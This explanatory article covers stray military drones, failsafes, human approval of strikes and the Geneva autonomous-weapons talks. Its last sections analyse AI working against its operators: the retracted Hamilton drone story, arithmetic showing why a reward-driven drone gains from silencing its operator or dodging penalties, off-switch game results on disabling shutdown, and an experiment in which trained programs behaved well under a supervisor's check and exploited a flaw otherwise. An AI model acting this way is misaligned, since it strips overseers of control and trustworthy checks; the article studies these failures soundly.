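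On 29 March two drones crashed in south-eastern Finland, the first known to have strayed there since Russia invaded Ukraine. Finnish forces had detected more than a hundred drones near the country's territory the previous weekend, according to Bloomberg's *Finland Warns Drone Activity to Continue After Breaches* (2026). Finland's criminal police and Border Guard investigated the four drones found on Finnish soil that spring and concluded that all had come from Ukraine and that nobody had aimed them at Finland. They found that strong interference with satellite signals over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). The drones carried explosives, but only one blew up when it fell.

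Stray drones have done more political than physical damage. One crashed at an oil storage site in Latvia in May, and the country's defence minister and prime minister both resigned. On 11 November, NATO scrambled jets after at least four drones entered Baltic airspace in one night, and authorities told people to take shelter, including in Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000. Officials reported no injuries (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

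Russia may have steered these drones into NATO countries, which would make them hijacked, or only pushed them off course while defending its ports, which would make them runaways. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia redirects them "on purpose", according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), and Lithuania's foreign minister agrees. Ukraine has an interest in that explanation, because the alternative is that its own weapons keep landing in friendly countries by accident.

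The best figures come from Estonia. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reported in December that defence minister Martin Herem had counted 39 Ukrainian drones entering the country's airspace that year, six of which crashed. Thousands of drones attacked Russian targets near Estonia over the same period, and most of the 39 were over Estonia for only minutes. Herem said possible causes included Russian air defence and human or technical error in a drone's settings. He also said nobody could explain why one drone flew over Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November before reaching Estonia.

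Thirty-nine brief crossings out of thousands of flights fit a side effect of port defence better than a dependable Russian method of sending drones where it liked. Deliberate diversion of some drones can't be ruled out, because a drone steered with false signals can leave the same wreckage as one that merely lost its way.

### Boats, missiles and guns

Malfunctioning drone boats have endangered people nearby. During a US Navy test off California in 2025, one autonomous boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another drove into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In another test a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment.

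*US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters investigation carried by TRT World, attributes both accidents to software failures and human error. A person with direct knowledge described breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This division resembles the one between an aerial drone's flight controller and its companion computer. When one program plans and another drives the motors, a lost or late command can leave a boat stopped or at full throttle.

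Automated air defences have killed people by hitting the wrong target. The Patriot, a US Army missile system, tracks objects by radar, sorts them into types and can fire with little human input. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for such missiles were so broad that a friendly jet could meet them while descending. The Tornado had also returned no identification signal, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

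On 2 April 2003 another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later described the Patriot as largely automatic and noted that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The missile fired at the Tornado went where its operators sent it. A person could have stopped that attack, but had only the computer's label to go on and hardly any time to question it.

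The other accident often cited in discussions of killer robots probably had a simpler cause. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun with computerised controls swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. Early press reports suggested a computer fault, but the official investigation blamed a mechanical failure. If that is right, the software did not select the targets, and the accident was an ordinary failure of heavy machinery.

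### How often drones crash

In June 2014 the Washington Post reported that more than 400 large US military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001. It found that the main causes included mechanical breakdowns, pilot error and bad weather. In more than a quarter of the crashes it examined, the link between the drone and its operator had failed or faltered around the time of the crash. None of the crashes killed anyone, though the Post described several near misses.

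Later counts suggest that the problem continued. The Post reported in 2016 that 20 large Air Force drones were destroyed or badly damaged in 2015, a record at the time. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, counted more than 250 crashes of larger military drones worldwide in the decade to 2018. That count is probably too low because many armed forces do not publish their losses.

These totals can't give a rate of escape because they leave out flight hours and count aircraft that fell beside their own runway together with those that disappeared over the horizon. The Estonian figures come closer because they compare the number of strays with the number of flights. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% of the drones that attacked targets near Estonia crossed into the country, despite Russian interference.

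## What stops a drone once its operators have lost control?

Most of the runaways described so far ran out of fuel or hit something, and a fighter jet shot one down. Designers build in other limits, and people on the ground can attack the drone, but each of these methods can fail.

### Limits built into the drone

Running out of energy is the only limit that no software fault or enemy signal can remove. It determines when a flight ends but not where, and some aircraft can fly for a very long time. Airbus's solar-powered Zephyr drone stayed up for 64 days in 2022 before it crashed in Arizona. A small drone can also stay dangerous for longer than it can fly, because it uses very little power once it lands and switches off its motors. Crews in Ukraine leave explosive quadcopters beside roads for hours to wait for a passing vehicle.

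A geofence is a virtual boundary in the drone's software. The autopilot compares its calculated position with a stored map and turns back, hovers or lands at the edge. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for camera drones, put one around central Washington after a man crashed a quadcopter on the White House lawn in January 2015. Ten years later it replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with on-screen warnings that a pilot can dismiss. A geofence therefore protects an area only as long as the manufacturer keeps it. It also fails when the calculated position is wrong, so a drone receiving spoofed satellite signals can cross the boundary while its software places it well inside.

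Aircraft that cannot hover also need room to turn. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² / (g · tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the angle of bank. A Reaper cruising at 300 km/h and banking at 30° needs about 1.2 km, so a boundary that triggers the turn at the line itself would let the aircraft fly more than a kilometre past it.

Flight termination means ending a flight deliberately, for instance by stopping the engine or releasing a parachute. The safest designs use a separate receiver and battery, so that a failed autopilot can't block the command. On 4 July 2019, a 95 kg demonstration drone made by Alauda, an Australian company, stopped responding at Goodwood in southern England. Its crew pressed the kill switch, but it had no effect. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace that airliners use, and came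 down about 40 metres from occupied houses when its battery ran out.

A termination command needs a working link, so some designers instead have the ground station send a continuous "keep flying" signal, and the drone ends its flight if the signal stops. This works when the radio fails, but it also lets an enemy bring the drone down by jamming the signal. An army that expects jamming will not want this on an attack drone, but an air show organiser probably should want it. With either design, someone has to accept a crash where there may be people.

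A warhead's safe-and-arm device keeps the sensitive explosive that starts a detonation apart from the main charge until it detects a real launch. US military standards call for at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions, so that one knock or one electrical fault can't arm the weapon. These devices protect the launch crew, but they don't stop a drone that arms normally and then flies to the wrong country. Workshop-made warheads may have much cruder protection. A warhead that fails to explode still endangers whoever finds it, as with the drones that came down in Finland with their explosives intact.

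The remaining limit is human authorisation, which means the weapon will not fire until a person approves the strike. If the link drops before then, the drone won't attack, though it is still a heavy object that will fall somewhere. This protection is lost if approval comes before launch. The crew that sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had approved an attack and could not withdraw its approval when people gathered by a nearby wall.

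If a drone's own software worked against its operators, a limit could be relied on only if the software couldn't change it. The software can't add fuel to the tank or reach a termination receiver that has no connection to the main computer, but it might well be able to edit a geofence stored in its own memory.

### Stopping a drone from outside

Jamming is the cheapest defence because one transmitter can affect every drone in range that relies on the frequencies it covers. It does little once a drone's last-mile guidance has locked on to a target, and it may not affect a drone that navigates by camera and has no radio.

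Guns and missiles can stop a drone regardless of its electronics. Guns are affordable but reach only a few kilometres, so a country needs many of them or some warning of the drone's route. Missiles reach much farther but cost far more. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while a Shahed, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia now also builds, costs tens of thousands of dollars. A defender who uses Patriots on Shaheds will run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

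Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that cost a few thousand dollars each and ram their target or explode beside it. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 185 km/h, so an interceptor flying at 300 km/h that starts 5 km behind needs 2.6 minutes and 13 km of flight to catch up. The same interceptor could not catch up with a jet-powered drone flying at 400 km/h and would have to meet it head-on.

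Nets stop small drones by catching their propellers or setting off the warhead before it reaches anything valuable. Both armies have covered stretches of road near the front with them. A net protects only what is underneath it, and a heavy drone will tear through it.

All these defences need someone ready to use them. In November, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo aimed at the military's lengthy approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Shooting at a drone can also endanger people on the ground, as it did in Palmdale in 1956. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, NATO aircraft shot down only a few. Polish newspapers reported that the worst damage to a house, in the village of Wyryki, probably came from a Polish F-16's missile.

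### How many drones do Ukraine's defences stop?

Ukraine's Air Force publishes a count after each night of long-range drone attacks. For the night of 6 to 7 September 2025, it reported that 747 of 810 drones, or 92%, were shot down or suppressed. In March 2026 Russia sent nearly 1,000 drones within about 24 hours, and the Air Force again claimed to have stopped more than nine in ten.

Not every drone counted as "stopped" was shot down, though. On 9 July 2025 the Air Force counted 728 drones and said it had dealt with 711, or 98%. Guns, missiles and other weapons shot down 296, or 41% of the total. The other 415 disappeared from radar or were lost to electronic interference, and many were decoys without a serious warhead. Neither percentage is false, but 98% is a poor guide to how often gunners and missile crews hit their targets.

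Other official figures are lower. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, put the effectiveness of air defence behind the front at 74% for September 2025, the same month as the 92% night. His figure presumably includes missiles, which are harder to stop. He also said that interceptor drones accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds downed around Kyiv in February 2026. If so, a weapon hardly used two years earlier had become the capital's main defence against them.

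All of these numbers come from Ukraine, whose Air Force has reasons to reassure the public and to hide from Russia which strikes succeeded. Russia publishes nothing to check them against, and researchers abroad who calculate monthly rates mostly start from the same Ukrainian reports. The count of launches is probably more accurate than the count of interceptions, because radar and listening posts track most of the drones, but some wrecks are never found. Large errors in the totals seem unlikely, because hundreds of unreported hits a night would be hard to hide in cities where so many people have phones.

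The nightly rates also leave out the small drones at the front. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research body, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. That figure includes failures from technical faults and pilot error as well as jamming. Ukraine achieved even its high rates against Shaheds with thousands of alert crews and a national tracking network, and a single unexpected drone over a city at peace would meet almost none of these defenses.

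### Drones that nobody can jam or recall

A drone that needs no radio link can't be stopped by jamming that link. Hindustan Times points out that it also doesn't give away its operator's position. Armies on a heavily jammed front therefore have strong reasons to remove the radio. But the radio also carries the order to come back, so without it, a crew that learns a minute after launch that the target is a shelter can't call off the attack.

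Fibre-optic drones partly avoid this dilemma. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it, which carries video one way and commands the other. Jammers don't affect the signal in the cable, so the pilot can watch until the last moment and turn the drone away. The cable adds weight and limits the range, commonly to 10 or 20 km, so a Shahed flying hundreds of kilometres could not use one. The cable can also snap on a tree, which cuts the link between the drone and its pilot.

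Mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, are another compromise. Hindustan Times reports that Russia began using them in 2025 and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. They give an operator more routes to the drone, but each route still uses radio signals that somebody could jam.

Recalling a drone requires far less data than steering it. Live video takes millions of bits per second, while an order to abort takes a few dozen bits in total, and a short message sent slowly can survive interference that destroys a video picture. A drone could in principle carry a receiver for that one order and never transmit. The V2U and the AI version of the Molniya reportedly have no such receiver. Adding one would make the drone heavier and more expensive, and an enemy who learned the code could call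 off the attack. The lack of any recall in drones like these is therefore partly their makers' decision, not only a consequence of jamming.

If a drone can't be recalled after launch, its crew can limit it beforehand to a small area, a short time and a narrow list of targets. These limits work without a communications link, but they can't account for a school bus that arrives later.

### Is human approval a real safeguard?

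Last-mile guidance and most official policies that promise human control keep a human decision in the attack. Defenders of an approval step argue that a person sees context the software wasn't trained to notice, such as a white flag or a child on a bicycle. The step also makes someone answerable for the strike, and if the link fails before approval, the weapon does not attack.

The main doubt is whether human approval is much of a safeguard when it takes only seconds. The Patriot system that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had a human in charge, but the crew had about a minute to act and the aircraft was mislabeled on their screen. In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving each target from a system called Lavender. The Israeli military rejects this account and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence,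 according to Hindustan Times.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training can help, though neither experiment tested soldiers in combat.

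A simple calculation shows why volume matters. If software proposes N targets a day, a share w of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, the number of wrongful strikes is

N · w · (1 − c)

If a system proposes ten strikes a day, 10% of them wrong, and human reviewers catch 80% of the errors, one wrongful strike gets through every five days on average. If it proposes 200 a day with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 16 get through each day, compared with 20 if nobody reviewed them. Both cases could have the same rules, with a human approving every strike.

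Some governments say that people are the weak point. Russia told diplomats in September 2026 that autonomous weapons offer advantages that could reduce harm under the laws of war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was diving at them, but the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing. This supports the narrower claim that a computer's reading can be better than a frightened crew's. However, the computers had measured altitude but had not judged whether the aircraft was a lawful target, which is the judgement an approval step is meant to protect.

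Reviewers' lack of time is also partly a choice. A ship's crew with a missile coming at them can't spend five minutes reviewing a strike, but a crew attacking a parked lorry often can, and a commander who wants more strikes per hour shortens the review. Approval does the most good when the reviewer has some evidence besides the software's label and can refuse without having to justify it, but the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't imply either condition.

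### The American rules

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Defences that a person supervises, such as guns that protect a ship, are largely exempt from the review.

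Two of its provisions address loss of control. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions. The 2012 version also barred uncrewed weapons whose operators choose the targets from selecting their own if communications failed. Last-mile guidance fits that provision.

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards. The deadline fell at the start of September, but Hindustan Times still described the existing wording as current policy in October.

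A new version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, foresees less human involvement. The Pentagon approved it in April without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's summary of the same report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

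A monitor who can cancel a strike is a weaker safeguard than a person who must approve it. If the monitor is distracted or the link drops, the strike goes ahead.

### The Geneva talks

International negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text.

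Their definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its maker intended. In another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explains that if the people planning an attack have identified a particular formation, that is a specific group of targets. If they instead give the weapon a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack, it falls under the definition. This draws the line roughly where the Red Cross definition does and leaves last-mile guidance outside the definition.

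The draft went further on keeping control than any earlier common text. Human Rights Watch (2026), writing during the final week, summarised paragraph 36 as calling for a responsible chain of command, limits on area, time and number of attacks, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Only a human would be allowed to change its targets or mission parameters. An earlier version, the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, also listed self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. Those would matter most for drones with no communications link, because nobody can deactivate them by command.

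Governments then read the requirements narrowly. Turkey stated for the record that the provision on mission parameters allows autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised, and that the text does not require constant direct human control. Russia held that each state should choose its own forms of control. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

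Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes in the last hours, and that the final version also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair told a later meeting that the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement keeps part of the idea of predictability, but it sets no standard for how often a safeguard has to work.

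The same convention has set such a standard before. A 1996 protocol requires that at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup mechanism so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The negotiators required these numbers, rather than a promise of good design, even for a machine far simpler than a drone that recognises objects.

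The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The meeting ended with the two-year drafting mandate. Under it, the experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, A News reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the path to a binding instrument "still open". Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the disputes left over from the summer.

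The Red Cross wants the eventual instrument to contain more than the September text. Its working paper (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature. Those weapons could attack a tank but not a civilian petrol station, even one that sells fuel to soldiers. Like every rule discussed in Geneva, these would apply to the people who choose and launch the weapon, so they could not stop a drone already in the air with no receiver.

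## Could a drone's software turn against its own operator?

None of the drones in the accidents and strikes described so far worked against its own crew, but the simulated drone in the US Air Force colonel's story did.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them. A human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes told the drone to leave a site alone. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes what Hamilton said happened next: "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective."

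Hamilton said the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send it orders.

The story went viral at the start of June, and the Air Force denied it. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." On 2 June the Society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said that the thought experiment came from outside the military and that the Air Force had never tested a weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, had no information about who outside the military had thought of it.

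Hamilton's story is not evidence that any drone, real or simulated, has attacked its operator. The War Zone questioned whether a headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton commanded a test group. That was reasonable while only the spokesperson had denied the story, but Hamilton's own retraction largely removes that doubt.

Hamilton still told the Society that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was "a plausible outcome". His claim is about how a certain kind of training works, and it can be tested with simple arithmetic.

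### Why silencing the operator would pay

The drone in the story learned through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method that adjusts a program to earn more of a numerical reward. Behaviours that earn more reward tend to become more common.

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and finds 20 sites on a mission. The operator forbids strikes on 30% of them, and a "no" locks the weapon for that site. If the drone obeys, it destroys 14 sites and earns 140 points. If the operator can't send a "no", it destroys all 20 and earns 200. Silencing the operator is therefore worth 60 points, or in general

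gain from silence = N · v · f

where N is the number of targets, v is the points for each one and f is the share the operator forbids. The gain grows with the operator's caution. An operator who forbids half the strikes, perhaps because the sites are near villages, makes silence worth 100 points.

The obvious remedy is to penalize the drone for killing its operator. The penalty has to exceed 60 points, because with a penalty of 50 the drone would still score 150, more than it gets for obeying. A penalty of 100 would make killing the operator score lower than obeying, but it would not apply if the drone stopped the orders in another way.

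| What the drone does | Points with no penalties | 100 off for killing the operator | 100 off for destroying the tower as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Kills the operator | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Destroys the tower | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Flies behind a ridge that blocks the radio | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The last row involves no attack on anyone, and a designer might easily overlook it. Even a time-consuming detour is worthwhile if the drone misses fewer than six targets because of it.

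The War Zone asked why the trainers in the story deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks altogether, for instance with a geofence. A block is stronger than a penalty because no number of points can outweigh it. But it covers only the acts its designers have listed, so a geofence around the operator would not protect a tower outside it.

Keeping the weapon locked until a "yes" arrives would do more, because a drone that killed its operator would then earn no more points. Hamilton's story works only if the drone may fire when it hears nothing. The "keep flying" signal described earlier has a similar effect, because destroying the transmitter ends the flight. However, as long as points depend on which orders arrive, a drone could still earn the 60 points for the six forbidden sites by getting a "yes" some other way, such as forging the message or labelling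 a lorry as a missile launcher in its report to the operator.

That incentive disappears only if the points depend on what the operator would have approved. Suppose the designers of a simulation decide in advance which 14 sites a properly informed operator would approve. The drone earns 10 points for each of those and loses 10 for each of the other six, whatever messages it receives. If it obeys, it still earns 140. If it silences the operator and attacks everything, it earns 140 − 60 = 80. Even a drone that could identify the right 14 without help would earn only 140, so silencing the operator never raises its score. The operator's orders now help the drone, because they show which sites would lose it points.

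Designers can write such a list in a simulator. On a real mission, the operator's orders may be the only record of what the operator thinks, and a scoring system that treats the lack of a "no" as approval brings back the original problem.

### The off-switch game

A machine might instead have to work out what its operator wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

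Suppose the action is a strike. The robot estimates a 70% chance that the strike is worth +10 to the operator and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an operator who knows her own mind will allow the good strike and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. In general, its incentive to do so is

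Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is what the action is worth to the human, π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first part is the value of waiting, and max(E[U], 0) is the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative when the human decides rationally, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

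The result changes if the robot is certain that the strike is worth +10. Waiting then gains it nothing, and if it expects the operator to refuse one good strike in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hamilton's drone was in this position because its scoring made every missile site worth destroying, and the operator's "no" could only lower its score.

A robot's reason to defer also depends on how good the human's decisions are. In the strike example, suppose the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, whether or not the strike should go ahead. Waiting is then worth 7 − 10e. At e = 0.3 this equals 4, the value of acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer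 the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't do much for them.

Later work has questioned the assumptions of *The Off-Switch Game*, which uses a particular model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworked the problem without that model. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results also depend on human feedback having no drawbacks. In the strike example, waiting scores 3 points more than acting, so the robot shouldn't wait if the target might drive away and the delay would lose more than 3 points. In combat, waiting for an answer is often harmful.

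Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a program has code that will delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the program knows which one the code was written for. Code that matches the system earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, but new code crashes the old system and loses 5.

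If the program always asks, the user can't tell which code she is approving, so she refuses whenever she has the old system, and the average score is 1 point. If the program runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the program and the user want exactly the same thing and both reason perfectly, the best plan sometimes involves acting without asking her. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the program ask less often.

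Drone crews have a version of this problem. The drone's camera captures the target, while the crew may know where friendly troops are, and a low-bandwidth radio link may carry only a label and a small picture. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can send all its information, the other can safely make the whole decision. This is a reason to send the operator all the drone's information, which is hard to do through jamming.

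In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved, under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, that an agent that prefers what happens when its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to stop people pressing it. Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the proof leaves out the request to stop. When a person asks a machine to stop, the machine learns that carrying on may go badly, and a machine that cares what people want should then prefer to stop. His paper is about catastrophes that threaten humanity, but the reply also applies to smaller machines. It helps little with Hamilton's drone, because a program that values only points for missile sites has no reason to care what a request implies.

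Thornley and others have also tried to train programs to be indifferent to how long they keep running. In a small grid world, a program collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewards it for collecting as many coins as it can in the time it has, and for choosing at random between a short game and a long one. The trained programs collect coins well and show little preference for a longer game. Thorstad objects that they would pass up a longer game half the time even if it offered far more coins. A survey drone with this indifference wouldn't resist a recall, but it might not save its battery to finish the survey.

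### Training that ignores interruptions

Whether a program learns to resist also depends on how its training handles interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions have taught it to avoid the job its designers most wanted it to do. In another setting, a robot could learn in the same way to avoid the person who can shut it down.

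Two standard training methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, treat the interruptions differently. Both keep estimating how many points each action will lead to. Sarsa bases its estimates on what actually happened next, including any stop that a person forced. Q-learning bases its estimates on the program making its own best choice next, so forced stops have no lasting effect on them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, a program trained with Q-learning learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They showed that this isn't true of Sarsa, but that it is true of a slightly modified version. They left open whether the same is possible for methods that adjust a program's behaviour directly, without keeping such estimates.

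*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of this problem. A program has to reach a goal on a grid, a supervisor may stop it on the way, and a button on the grid disables the off switch. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ran four training methods on a version of the test. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but ordinary Sarsa learned to, as did an evolution strategy, a method that makes random changes to a program and keeps those that raise its score.

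Hamilton's outcome is therefore plausible with some training methods and not with others. Langlois and Everitt also found a drawback to the safer methods in a second test, where the program could drink whisky that earned a small reward but made its later movements random. Programs trained with the two methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that interfered with their actions, including damage they did to themselves. A drone trained this way might accept orders to stop but fail to avoid icing that weakened its controls.

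Their most worrying result came from another small simulation, in which a program could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Before each real run, a supervisor checked the program's behaviour in simulation, and the program lost points if it was caught exploiting the flaw. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a program that behaved honestly in the check and exploited the flaw in the real run. Programs trained with Q-learning exploited it in both, so the supervisor caught them every time. Langlois and Everitt considered those programs arguably preferable, because their fault was visible. These experiments used tiny artificial worlds with a handful of possible situations, so they can't show how often a drone maker's training would produce the same behaviour. But they show that a program can learn to pass a safety check dishonestly without reasoning about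 anything, and that makers can't rely on a simulated test alone.

### What the story needs, and what an attack drone has

For Hamilton's story to come true, four conditions have to hold for the same drone:

- Its training rewarded it for results on the mission, such as targets destroyed.
- It can do something that affects the operator or the operator's orders.
- Its software in some way represents the operator's role, at least well enough to predict that a certain act will stop the refusals.
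- Its training or its own reasoning finds the trick.

A typical present-day attack drone combines an image recogniser with a fixed script for flying to an area, searching it and diving on the best match. The recogniser usually learns from labelled pictures, and its score depends on whether it names the object correctly, regardless of whether anything hits that object. The script has no score because people wrote it as a list of steps. If the virtual-reality training that Kushnikov described for the Zaporizhzhia drone used rewards, they were presumably for following an object, and an operator's refusal wouldn't have reduced them.

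An attack drone comes closest to meeting the condition about affecting the operator, because it could destroy a control post or an antenna. But the script lets it dive only on the kinds of object its makers listed. If an antenna mast got onto that list by mistake, the drone might hit its own side's mast. That would be a wrong-target accident, because cutting off the operator's signals wouldn't serve any goal of the software. If the drone has no receiver, it can't get orders anyway, so destroying the antenna wouldn't block any.

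Such a drone's usual inputs are camera images and position estimates, and these don't represent the operator, just as the reported contents of the Zaporizhzhia module didn't. A program would need information connecting the tower to the refusals to learn that destroying the tower stops them.

The software would also have to discover the trick. A drone that explodes on its target can't learn from its own mistakes, so the trial and error would have to happen in a simulator, over many thousands of runs. Someone would have to build the operator's post and tower into that simulator as objects the drone could destroy, and make their destruction stop the orders. A simulator for practising attacks on tanks needs neither feature. Hamilton's thought experiment assumes such a simulator, though it is one of the least likely parts of the story.

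A typical attack drone therefore meets at most one of the four conditions, and only in part. Armed forces don't publish how they train most of their software, and some experimental aircraft may come closer. An aircraft trained by reinforcement learning in a detailed simulation of a whole battle, including its own side's command posts, would be the most likely to meet all four.

### Software that already knows what an operator is

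A large language model is a general AI model trained mainly on text, which can also write code and issue commands to other software. It could meet the last two conditions without a special simulator. Its training text includes many descriptions of operators, orders and off switches, so it can represent the operator's role before anyone connects it to a machine. It can also work out a plan by reasoning, without thousands of trial runs. How well such a model can control a drone or a robot is a separate matter.

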